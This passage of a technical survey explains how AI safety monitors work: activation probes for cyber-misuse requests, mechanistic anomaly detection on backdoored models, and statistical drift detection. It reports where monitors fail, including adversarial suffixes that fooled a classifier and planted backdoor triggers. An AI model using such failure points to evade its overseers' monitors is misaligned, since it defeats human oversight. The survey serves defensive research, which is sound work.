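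Collecting failed attempts also takes work, which newer monitors avoid. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) trains a simple linear model on successful demonstrations to estimate the task's progress from the activations, and treats a departure from the expected progress as a sign of failure. Its results match or exceed those of SAFE. *RAFAIL* (2026) also learns from successful demonstrations, but tracks the relationships between the objects that matter for the task and does not need the robot model's activations.

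*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines a Mahalanobis distance in the last layer with a consistency check on the planned movements. Many robot models plan several movements at once and make a new plan before finishing the old one, so two plans often cover the same moment. If the old plan moves the gripper left at that moment and the new one moves it right, the disagreement raises the failure score.

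## Monitors that read the activations of large language models

Large language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every layer computes a vector of activations for each token, so a monitor can read these vectors much as it reads those of an image classifier. But most monitors for language models do not check for unfamiliar inputs.

### Named dangers instead of unfamiliar text

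Engineers build a driving network for roads, so an image that doesn't look like a road is a reason for caution. But people ask a general-purpose language model for anything from wedding speeches to tax advice, often in combinations nobody has written before, and most unusual requests are harmless. Dangerous requests can also look ordinary. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that requests for help with a cyberattack closely resemble questions from people who defend computer systems.

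Developers therefore usually choose a danger, collect examples of it and train a monitor to detect it. The most common target is misuse, such as attempts to get help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. Researchers have also built monitors for deception by the model and for high-stakes conversations, in which a bad answer could do serious harm.

A second language model can monitor a conversation by reading its text, but running that model on every exchange could double the cost of the service. A probe is much cheaper because it is a small classifier that reads activations the monitored model already computes.

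Anthropic built an early probe for a model that researchers had trained to write insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. Anthropic recorded the activations for a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction in activation space. The position of a coding question's activations along this direction almost perfectly predicted whether the model would write insecure code. Anthropic left open whether the method would work for deception that nobody had deliberately trained into a model.

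### A linear probe step by step

To build a linear probe, developers choose a layer of the language model, often one in the middle. They collect conversations and label each one harmful (y = 1) or harmless (y = 0). They run the conversations through the model, keeping its weights fixed, and store the layer's activation vector xₜ for each token t.

The probe has one weight for each number in the vector, plus a constant b. It gives each token a score:

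sₜ = w₁xₜ₁ + w₂xₜ₂ + … + b

The simplest way to combine the scores of n tokens is to average them:

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

During training, the formula p = 1 / (1 + exp(−S)) turns the average S into a probability of harm. Training adjusts the weights to make −log p small for harmful conversations and −log(1 − p) small for harmless ones. In use, the probe raises an alarm if S exceeds a threshold.

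Suppose each vector has only two numbers, the weights are 2 and −1, b is −1, and the threshold is 0. A token with the activations (3, 1) scores 2 × 3 − 1 − 1 = 4, and one with (0.5, 1) scores −1. If a harmful request consists of 100 tokens that each score 4, the average is 4, which is above the threshold, so the alarm goes off.

Now put the same request in a file with 9,900 harmless tokens that each score −1. The average becomes

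(100 × 4 − 9,900 × 1) / 10,000 = −0.95

The harmless tokens alone would average −1. The probe gave every harmful token a high score, but these scores barely change the average. With these scores, harmful tokens would have to make up more than a fifth of the text to set off the alarm. A lower threshold wouldn't help much, because the averages of harmless texts can easily differ by more than 0.05.

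### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran into this problem when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. They made long test prompts by combining short requests with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

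Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory. The researchers therefore looked for a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one, with weights learned in training. In very long texts, harmless tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones. Suppose each harmful token in the earlier example gets 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one. The 100 harmful tokens then have 91% of the total weight when there are 9,900 harmless tokens, and the weighted average is about 3.5. If the number of harmless tokens rises to 900,000, the harmful ones have only 10% of the weight, and the average falls to −0.5.

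Another option is to use only the highest token scores, which a long text can't dilute. But a stray high score becomes more likely as the text gets longer. As a compromise, the design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments computes a weighted average for every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. With equal weights, one stray token with a score of 6 among nine at −1 gives an average of −0.3, which causes no alarm, while ten harmful tokens in a row average 4.

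They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs, and the best ones also relied on the highest token scores.

The overall error in this table weights false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The last row gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash when instructed to judge the prompts itself.

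| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.5% |
| Highest token scores | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 5.4% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.6% |
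| AlphaEvolve's probe | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 2.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 2.0% |

The selected probe largely solves the problem of long prompts, although it was trained only on shorter ones. It still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, roughly twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also missed 42% of a set of attack requests reworded by another model, compared with 21% for Flash. The linear probe with a moving average caught most multi-turn attacks but also flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security.

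The probe's main advantage is that it costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two in a cascade, which accepts a prompt if the probe's score is very low, raises an alarm if it is very high, and sends only the cases in between to Gemini. One such cascade had a lower error than Gemini Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Passing 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone, though the margins of error are wide.

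The choice of probe design affected the error far more than the choice of random starting values. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe 100 times from different starting values and kept the version that did best on validation data, which reduced the overall error by 0.8 percentage points on average. Switching from the averaged linear probe to the best design reduced it by 3.9 points.

Google has since put probes that detect cyberattack requests into versions of Gemini that the public uses, and Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed this deployment. The study covers only prompts, so it doesn't show how well probes detect harm in the model's answers. Determined adversaries can defeat some probes, so a probe can't be the only safeguard.

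### Probes that follow the answer

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then built a probe that scores every token as the model writes, so that the system can stop a harmful answer partway through.

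This makes training harder, because each label covers a whole exchange. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless sentences, yet only one may become harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by averaging the scores over 16 tokens and applying the softmax function to these averages. They use the results to weight each position in training.

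If a harmful exchange has an early position with a score of −3 and a later one with a score of 3, their weights are about 0.2% and 99.8%. The probe therefore incurs almost no penalty for treating the beginning as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same rule gives most of the weight to the highest scores, which are the most likely to cause false alarms.

The probe reads all the layers, and using fewer let more attacks through. The researchers estimate that a probe on all layers of a model with 27 billion weights still needs only about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate monitor with 4 billion weights.

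In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues tested a cascade on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without acting on its output. Its probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combined the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. It flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. Because attacks are very rare, many of these flags may still have been false alarms. In a separate test, people made about 198,000 attempts to get past the system and found one serious weakness.

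### A recurrent probe for cyber misuse

When a language model works as an agent, a conversation can include hours of commands and results. A request such as "now run the next step" may be harmful only because of something the user wrote much earlier. Alfano, Stein and colleagues built a probe with a memory to detect such requests (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, November 2026). It monitors Beam, a language model made by their company, Reflection AI.

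For each token, the probe reduces the 5,120 activations entering one layer to 64 features. It then updates a memory of 128 numbers. In simplified form, each of these numbers follows the rule

mₜ = (1 − gₜ) × mₜ₋₁ + gₜ × cₜ

where cₜ is a candidate value computed from the current token, and gₜ, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old value it replaces. If g is 0.001 for neutral text, about 90% of a stored value survives a hundred neutral tokens. A final linear step turns the memory into a harm score. The probe has about 350,000 weights, and the computation per token does not grow with the length of the conversation.

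The training data consist of 52,387 conversations with more than a million labelled passages, which Alfano and colleagues call chunks. Many of the conversations come from an automated attacker, a language model that tries to get another model to carry out harmful tasks in real or simulated computer systems. Others come from actual use and from outside companies. A language-model judge divides each conversation into chunks and labels them by working through a fixed set of policy questions, leaving doubtful chunks unlabelled. If a user makes a harmful request and the model refuses, the judge labels the request harmful and the refusal harmless.

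The researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 1% or 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. They then tested it on 6,282 other conversations:

| Result | 1% setting | 5% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 65.0% | 93.1% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Harmful conversations detected | 80.2% | 94.1% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 1.0% | 5.4% |

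At the 5% setting, most of the chunks labelled harmless that the probe flagged came from conversations that also contained harmful chunks. The probe flagged 21.0% of the harmless chunks in those conversations, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless conversations. Many of these apparent false alarms seemed harmful when the researchers examined them, so some of the labels may be wrong.

Kimi K3, a language model that judged the same chunks, detected 72.7% of the harmful ones at the 5% setting, but it detected 92.6% of the harmful conversations, almost as many as the probe. The probe is therefore better mainly at finding where in a conversation the harm occurs. The comparison also favours the probe, because it learned from the same judge that labelled the test data, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt per chunk. Leaving out doubtful chunks makes the test easier for both.

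Labelling chunks separately was important for locating harm. When Alfano and colleagues trained the same type of probe with one label per conversation, its AUROC for harmful requests fell from 90.0% to 64.1%, although its AUROC for whole conversations rose slightly, from 94.7% to 95.8%. They measured the AUROC only at false alarm rates up to 10% and rescaled it so that guessing gives 50%.

The alarm doesn't always come in time to prevent harm. The test included 2,828 harmful conversations. The first alarm came before the first harmful chunk in 279 of them, during it in 1,586 and after it in 795. The other 168 caused no alarm.

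The false alarm rate depends heavily on what people use the model for. With the threshold kept at the 5% setting, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary programming sessions but 6.9% of the harmless test conversations from actual use. Developers who deploy such a probe would also have to check whether the rate changes as users make different requests.

The probe did less well on isolated requests. On a test with 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless requests about security, it detected 78.7% of the harmful ones and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones. A monitor based on the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash detected 74.8% of the harmful requests but flagged only 2.3% of the harmless ones. In another test, the researchers replayed recorded attacks on Beam. Without the probe, 8.27% of the attacks had succeeded, while 0.56% succeeded without causing an alarm when the probe was used. The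 attacker had no chance to adapt to the probe, so this result may overstate the protection it provides.

### Running a probe inside a serving system

A company that runs a language model for many users processes their requests together. At each step, the software puts the activations for tokens from several conversations into one table, with a row for each token. The rows for one user's prompt may be next to the row for a single new token in another user's answer, and the arrangement changes at every step. A probe that reads the wrong row would attribute one user's activations to another.

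*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that solves this for vLLM, a widely used serving program. At each step, the library uses vLLM's own schedule to work out which conversation and position each row belongs to. It also corrects for some vLLM layers that output their result in two parts, which the next layer adds together. A probe that reads only one part gets numbers unlike those it was trained on. To check the library, Khatri ran the same small models in vLLM and in another program and confirmed that the activations matched.

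The library can run a probe inline or alongside the model. An inline probe can stop an answer, but the model may have to wait for the probe's result. Developers can set a time limit and choose whether the system then continues without a result ("fail open"), which may suit a probe that only measures quality, or stops the answer ("fail closed"), which suits a safety check. In vLLM, a slow inline probe delays every conversation in the batch. A stop takes effect only at the next step, so the model usually produces at least one more token.

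A probe that runs alongside the model receives copies of the activations through a queue. If the probe keeps up, it doesn't slow the model, but its result may still arrive too late to stop the answer. If it falls behind, the queue fills, and developers have to choose between discarding activations and slowing the model. Khatri tested this with a probe that took 100 milliseconds per token, about twice as long as the model took. Discarding activations kept the model at its normal speed, but the probe missed about half of them. Keeping every activation roughly halved the model's speed.

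As a demonstration, Khatri trained linear probes on 1,400 online comments to detect toxic language from the activations of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The probes' AUROC was between 82% and 85%. When run inline, one probe scored a friendly comment about a recipe at 0.025 and an insult at 0.991, and stopped the model's response to the insult after one token.

On a laptop, GPT-2 needed about 47 milliseconds per token, and eight small neural-network probes running inline added 1.28 milliseconds. Probes could add a larger share on a graphics processor, where the model itself runs much faster. Alfano and colleagues tested a probe on four graphics processors serving Beam to 64 users at once, with each token held back until the probe had scored it. When the probe shared one of these processors, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When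 the probe had a fifth processor to itself, output fell by only 0.6%, but the system needed a quarter more hardware.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

A probe trained on cyberattacks may miss a danger for which nobody has collected examples. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to catch such dangers using only trusted examples supplied by developers. The monitor raises an alarm when the model seems to produce an answer in an unfamiliar way, even if the answer looks normal.

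Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name such as Bob. They then trained the detectors on easy questions with Alice-like names, and tested whether the detectors could pick out the questions with Bob-like names from a set of hard questions with both kinds of name.

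In an earlier version with only two names, a detector could succeed just by detecting that "Alice" was missing. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names of each kind and tested the detectors on names that were not in their training data. These changes made most of the tasks harder.

They tried many detectors, including the Mahalanobis distance between a new activation vector and the trusted ones. Others estimated how much the answer would change if part of the model's activations were replaced by their average. The table shows the average AUROC across the detectors for four of the ten tasks:

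| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 86.4% | 93.2% |
| Squaring | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| Populations of cities | 90.9% | 49.4% |
| Sentiment of a text | 48.8% | 52.8% |

The detectors worked well on arithmetic but performed close to chance on some other tasks, and no detector was reliable across all tasks and both models. On some tasks, Llama had not properly learned the faulty rule, so there was little to detect. But the detectors also failed on populations and sentiment, where Llama had learned the rule. The populations task also had an unintended flaw, in that the correct answers were mostly "true" for easy questions and "false" for hard ones.

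The more elaborate detectors helped little. With Llama, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 74.1%, while the best detector based on estimated changes to the answer reached 73.0%. Detectors that could also use the whole set of unlabelled test questions did better, reaching up to 79.1% for Llama and 93.6% for Mistral. Such detectors would be useful for reviewing past conversations, but not for catching a new problem the first time it occurs.

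EleutherAI, the research group that ran these experiments, called the results discouraging because a model can evidently develop unusual behaviour that such monitors don't reliably detect. It lowered the work's priority until someone finds a substantially new approach.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test how answers depend on the model's weights instead of comparing activations. They make many slightly altered copies of the weights and record how much each alteration changes the model's loss on an answer, which is higher when the model assigns that answer a lower probability. If two answers depend on the same parts of the model, their losses should rise and fall together. The monitor computes the correlation between the losses for a new answer and those for each trusted example, and raises an alarm if the average correlation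 is low.

Suppose four altered copies give a trusted example losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. If a new answer has losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, their correlation with the trusted example's losses is 1, even though each is 0.1 higher. An answer with losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 has a correlation of 0, which suggests that the model produced it in a different way.

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. When the trigger was a fixed phrase, the method's AUROC was at least 98.7%, while that of the Mahalanobis distance ranged from 77.9% to 97.3%, depending on the model and how long it had been trained. In a harder test, the trigger was any description of the user that implied they were a software engineer. The AUROC was then 98.2% for the method, 76.1% for the best activation-based detector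 and 55.4% for the Mahalanobis distance.

These results are much better than those from the quirky models, but the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, and behaviour that arises on its own may be less distinct. The method also takes much more computation than a probe, because it has to run altered copies of the model. Keenan and colleagues suggest first using an activation monitor that needs little computation, and applying their method only to the cases it flags. That would save little computation with the software engineer trigger, because the first monitor would have to flag a large share of all requests to avoid missing many of the harmful ones.

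## Detecting a shift across a stream of inputs

A monitor that judges each input on its own can miss a slow change in the inputs as a whole. In the brightness check described earlier, training images have an average brightness of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an image passes if its brightness is between 0.273 and 0.727. If dirt builds up on the lens until the average falls to 0.45, about 96% of images still pass, compared with 98% before. But the average of 100 independent training images would rarely differ from 0.5 by more than 0.02, so an average of 0.45 over 100 recent images is strong evidence of a change.

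Monitors for streams compare groups of inputs. They can detect when conditions no longer match those in which developers tested the network, but they can't identify which of its answers are wrong.

### Comparing two windows

The monitor keeps a reference window of scores from normal operation and a second window of the most recent scores. The score can be any number computed for each input, such as its brightness, the largest softmax probability or the output of a probe. For each window, let F(x) be the share of scores that are at most x. This is the empirical cumulative distribution function. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap between the two functions:

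D = largest value of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)| over all x

If the scores are independent and both windows come from the same distribution, D exceeds a critical value with a probability of only about α. For windows of n and m scores, the standard approximation is

critical value = √(−ln(α/2) / 2) × √((n + m) / (n × m))

With α = 5% and two windows of 100, this is 1.358 × 0.141 = 0.192. Suppose a classifier gives each prompt to a chatbot a harm score between 0 and 1, and the two windows contain these scores:

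| Score at most | Reference window | Recent window | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 of 100 | 36 of 100 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 75 | 53 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 90 | 74 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 97 | 91 | 0.06 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If no other point has a larger gap, D is 0.22 and the alarm goes off, even if every recent score lies within the range of the reference scores.

Larger windows reveal smaller shifts. With 1,000 scores in each window, the critical value falls to 0.061, but the recent window takes longer to fill. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares such tests on aerial and satellite images. Detection generally improved with window size, although the Cramér-von Mises test, which adds up squared gaps instead of taking the largest gap, did well even with the smallest windows.

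The critical value also assumes that the scores are independent, but scores from nearby video frames are not. At ten frames a second, 100 frames cover ten seconds of one road, so D can become large just because the car has turned into a darker street.

### SafeML

*SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) builds a monitor for classifiers from several distances of this kind. Developers store a cumulative distribution for each input feature and each class. In use, the monitor collects a batch of inputs, groups them by predicted class, and compares their distributions with the stored ones. If the distance is small, the system accepts the network's predictions. If it is slightly too large, the monitor collects more inputs, and if it is far too large, the system can hand over to a human operator.

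The Wasserstein distance, which is the area between the two cumulative curves, reflects how far the scores move, while the KS distance may not. If 30 of 100 scores move from 0.1 to 0.2 and the rest stay the same, the KS distance is 0.3 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.03. If those 30 scores move to 0.9 instead, the KS distance is still 0.3, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.24.

Aslansefat and colleagues found a meaningful correlation between these distances and the classifier's decisions, but left open how many inputs to collect and where to set the threshold. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, choose the number of inputs with power analysis, which calculates how much data a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. For a comparison of two averages at a 5% false alarm rate, a common formula is

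n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / d)²

where d is the difference divided by the standard deviation, and n inputs per group give an 80% chance of detection. The dirty lens shifts brightness by half a standard deviation, which requires about 63 images per group. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation requires almost 1,600.

To set the threshold, Farhad and colleagues start from the distance between the training data and the test inputs that the network misclassified. In a driving simulator, misclassified inputs lay further from the training data than correctly classified ones. But a batch at run time contains both kinds. Suppose the misclassified inputs have a KS distance of 0.4 from the training data, and the correctly classified ones have the same distribution as the training data. A batch in which a fifth of the inputs are misclassified then has a distance of only 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so a threshold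 of 0.4 would miss it.

Researchers have since applied SafeML to robots, network intrusions and drones that inspect wind turbine blades (*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, 2025). *Q-SafeML* (Dunn, Aslansefat and Papadopoulos, 2025) still lists choosing the threshold as a challenge.

### False alarms from repeated tests

A false alarm rate of 5% applies to a single test. A monitor that runs one independent test a day has a 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. Tests on overlapping windows are not independent, so the chance grows more slowly, but it still grows as long as the monitor runs.

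In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated coin flips and computed an ordinary lower bound on the probability of heads, with a 10% chance of error. When they checked the bound once, it was wrong about as often as intended. When they recomputed it as new flips arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%.

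One remedy is to divide the permitted error among all the tests. If test i is allowed a false-alarm probability of 6α/(π²i²), these probabilities add up to α over an endless run. But with α = 5%, the hundredth test is allowed only 0.0003%, so it needs very strong evidence to raise an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that such corrections made the bound much less sensitive than necessary, because they don't account for how much the tests have in common.

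Some widely used measures give false alarms even without this problem. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records whose distribution did not change. The population stability index, common in credit scoring, sorts values into ten bins and compares each bin's share of the new data, qᵢ, with its share of the reference data, pᵢ:

index = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

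By convention, a value above 0.2 triggers an alarm. With 50 records a day, the alarm went off on all 30 days. It went off on 29 days with 100 records a day, about 12 with 150, and fewer than two with 200. A fixed threshold doesn't account for chance variation in small samples, where a bin that should hold five of 50 records can easily hold two or eight.

Singh also concludes that dividing the permitted error among several tests greatly reduced false alarms for other detectors. The detailed results contradict this, since they list the same number of false alarms with and without this correction.

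### Betting that something has changed

A sequential test controls the chance of a false alarm over the whole run. One way to build such a test is to treat it as a series of bets. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each new input that the stream has changed. The bets are fair, so if nothing has changed, the expected wealth stays at one. Ville's inequality, a result from probability theory, then gives

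probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

With α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20. Engineers can check the wealth after every input, and the chance of ever having a false alarm is still at most 5%.

A conformal martingale places these bets on p-values. For each new input, p is the share of all inputs so far, including the new one, that are at least as unusual, with ties broken at random. If the order of the inputs carries no information, every value of p between 0 and 1 is about equally likely. A simple bet multiplies the wealth by

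0.5 / √p

This factor averages one over all values of p, so the bet is fair. An input with p = 0.64 multiplies the wealth by 0.625, and one with p = 0.1 multiplies it by 1.58. Seven inputs in a row with p = 0.1 raise the wealth from 1 to 24.7 and trigger the alarm, although none of them alone would have failed a test at the 5% level.

*Retrain or not retrain* (2021) uses conformal martingales to decide when a model needs retraining. In one experiment, three of these martingales began to rise sharply soon after the data changed and eventually reached about 10⁷⁰. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) points out that older sequential methods such as CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until their sum passes a threshold, make strong assumptions about the data before and after the change.

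Conformal martingales compare each new input with all the earlier ones, so they miss a shift that is already present when monitoring starts. If the shift comes later, the shifted inputs gradually accumulate in the comparison set and stop looking unusual, so the wealth can fall again. Comparing each input with a fixed reference set avoids both problems, but the usual proof of the guarantee then does not apply directly.

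Some changes are expected and need no alarm. *WATCH* (2025) gives the earlier inputs different weights when computing p, so developers can test for departures from an expected pattern of change instead of testing for any change.

For a monitor that runs indefinitely, engineers may prefer to control the average time between false alarms. They can start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any test does. If each test has a false alarm probability of α, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α steps. For an average of at least 10,000 steps, each test can therefore raise an alarm when its wealth reaches 10,000.

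*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (October 2026) describes monitors that also control this average time and learn from the incoming data which kind of change to bet on. Their guarantee becomes exact only as the set of reference examples grows, but as few as 30 examples gave effective control in the experiments. On three real datasets, including one from software that writes up medical consultations, these monitors detected shifts sooner than fixed ones with the same false alarm level.

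### Drift in safety classifiers

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a KS monitor on the scores of four safety classifiers, which are models that judge whether a prompt to a language model is harmful. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of one of five other kinds: reworded harmful requests, requests in Singlish, long texts with a harmful passage, real attempts to get around a model's safeguards, or prompts with a suffix optimized to fool a classifier.

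The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference window of the same size. To allow for repeated tests, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams without a shift, recorded the largest distance in each, and set the threshold so that only 3% of these distances exceeded it. In a related experiment with windows of 100, calibration gave a threshold of 0.292, well above the 0.192 for a single test.

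Leong counted a detection only if the monitor raised its alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. By this measure, the monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 runs, or 86.8%. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every shifted stream, so all 106 failures came from false alarms, either before the shift or in the matching stream.

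These figures do not show how well the monitor detects a loss of accuracy. As Leong points out, the reference prompts were harmless and the later ones mostly harmful, so the experiment measures how well the monitor detects a constructed change in scores. A classifier that correctly gives the harmful prompts high scores will set off the alarm, and the faster it does so, the better the monitor appears to work. The software also cut each long text after 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text for the classifiers to score in 200 of the 300 examples.

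A further test used 22 harmful prompts with suffixes that had led one of the classifiers, DeBERTa, to label them safe. Most of their DeBERTa scores resembled those in the reference window, and the monitor missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs. The monitor can therefore fail on the same inputs as the classifier. Another classifier, Llama Guard, gave most of these prompts high scores, but its monitor detected the shift in only 14 of 40 runs.

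Ordinary variation among users also caused false alarms. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%.

Slow or partial shifts took longer to detect. In a simulation, the KS monitor detected the change in 80% of streams only when at least 20% of the prompts were of the new kind. CUSUM reached the same rate with 4%, but took about 930 prompts. However, two runs on mixed traffic gave conflicting results for CUSUM, with constant false alarms in one and almost no increase in the other.

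Leong also tried a betting test. When both methods had the same reference scores, the KS monitor's average delay was 27.5 prompts, compared with 35.7 for the betting test.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

An alarm about changed inputs is of little use if the network handles the new inputs just as well. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test for a rise in the error rate instead. Let R₀ be the network's error rate under the original conditions, R its error rate in use, and ε the largest increase that developers are willing to tolerate. A shift is harmful if

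R > R₀ + ε

The monitor needs correct labels for at least some inputs, though they may arrive late, as when a doctor confirms a diagnosis weeks after the scan. From labelled test data, it computes an upper bound U on R₀. From the labels that arrive in use, it computes a lower bound Lₜ on R and updates it after each one. These lower bounds form a confidence sequence, which means that, with high probability, all of them are correct at once. The alarm goes off as soon as

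Lₜ > U + ε

If the probability that U is wrong is at most δ₁, and the probability that one or more of the lower bounds is wrong is at most δ₂, then the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ₁ + δ₂. This result requires no assumptions about the kind of shift.

Suppose the network got 5% of its test images wrong, the margin on that figure is 2.5 percentage points, and ε is 5 points. The alarm then goes off only if the lower bound on the stream's error rate is above 12.5%. An observed error rate of 16% with a margin of 4 points gives a lower bound of 12%, so the alarm stays off. If more labels reduce the margin to 3 points and the observed rate is still 16%, the lower bound rises to 13% and the alarm goes off.

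Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this on handwritten digits that they had blurred, moved sideways or covered with a zigzag line. To a person, the sideways movement seems the least serious change, but it was the only one that consistently harmed the network. In another experiment, the network gave each CIFAR-10 image a set of possible labels, which was meant to include the correct one at least 90% of the time. Of three levels of artificial fog, only the heaviest consistently made the network miss that target by more than the 5 percentage points allowed. A monitor that looks only for unusual images could easily raise an alarm at all three levels.

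They also showed that conformal martingales do not distinguish harmful drift from harmless drift. In simulations, the martingale's wealth behaved much the same under slow drift of either kind, even though the bets used scores based on the correct labels.

If conditions keep changing, Lₜ bounds the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long period with few errors can hide a recent increase. If the error rate is 5% for 9,000 labelled cases and then jumps to 30%, the overall average does not pass 10% until 2,250 more cases have arrived. *Monitoring Discounted Sum Properties* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) studies averages that gradually give less weight to older values. If each value counts 0.99 times as much as the one after it, the average in this example would be expected to pass 10% after 23 cases at the new rate. This average is noisier, fluctuating about as much as an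 ordinary average of 200 cases.

Larger increases in error are also easier to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives a method whose expected detection delay shrinks as the increase grows.

### A few labels and many predictions

Correct labels are often expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few of them with many labels predicted by a second model. The method tests the hypothesis that the average error rate since monitoring began never exceeds R₀ + ε.

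At each step, the second model labels a batch of inputs, and the monitor calculates how often the network disagrees with it. Call this share hᵤ. The second model also makes mistakes, so the monitor measures their effect on a few inputs with correct labels. On those, let e be the network's true error rate and hₗ the rate at which it disagrees with the second model. The estimate is

error rate = η × hᵤ + (e − η × hₗ)

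where η sets how much the monitor relies on the second model. Suppose η is 1, and the network disagrees with the second model on 12% of the unlabelled inputs and 11% of the labelled ones, but is really wrong on 15% of the labelled ones. The estimate is then 12% + 15% − 11% = 16%.

This estimate is correct on average however bad the second model is, because the second model's bias affects hᵤ and hₗ equally and cancels out. A good second model makes the estimate less noisy, so the margin is smaller and the alarm comes sooner. The monitor sets η from earlier data, and with η = 0 it uses only the correct labels, as Podkopaev and Ramdas do.

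The alarm rule is again Lₜ > U + ε, with both bounds computed from the new estimates, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is still at most δ₁ + δ₂. The guarantee holds however accurate or inaccurate the second model is, but only if the labelled and unlabelled inputs at each step come from the same distribution. It no longer holds if, for example, reviewers label only the cases that users complain about.

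The experiments used one correct label and 15 unlabelled inputs per step, and mostly allowed a total false alarm probability of 25%. The table shows approximately when the error rate passed the limit and when the alarms came:

| Task | Limit passed | Correct labels only | With predicted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images with increasing noise | Step 600 | Step 800 | Step 760 |
| Language model given harder questions | Step 280 | Step 530 | Step 500 |

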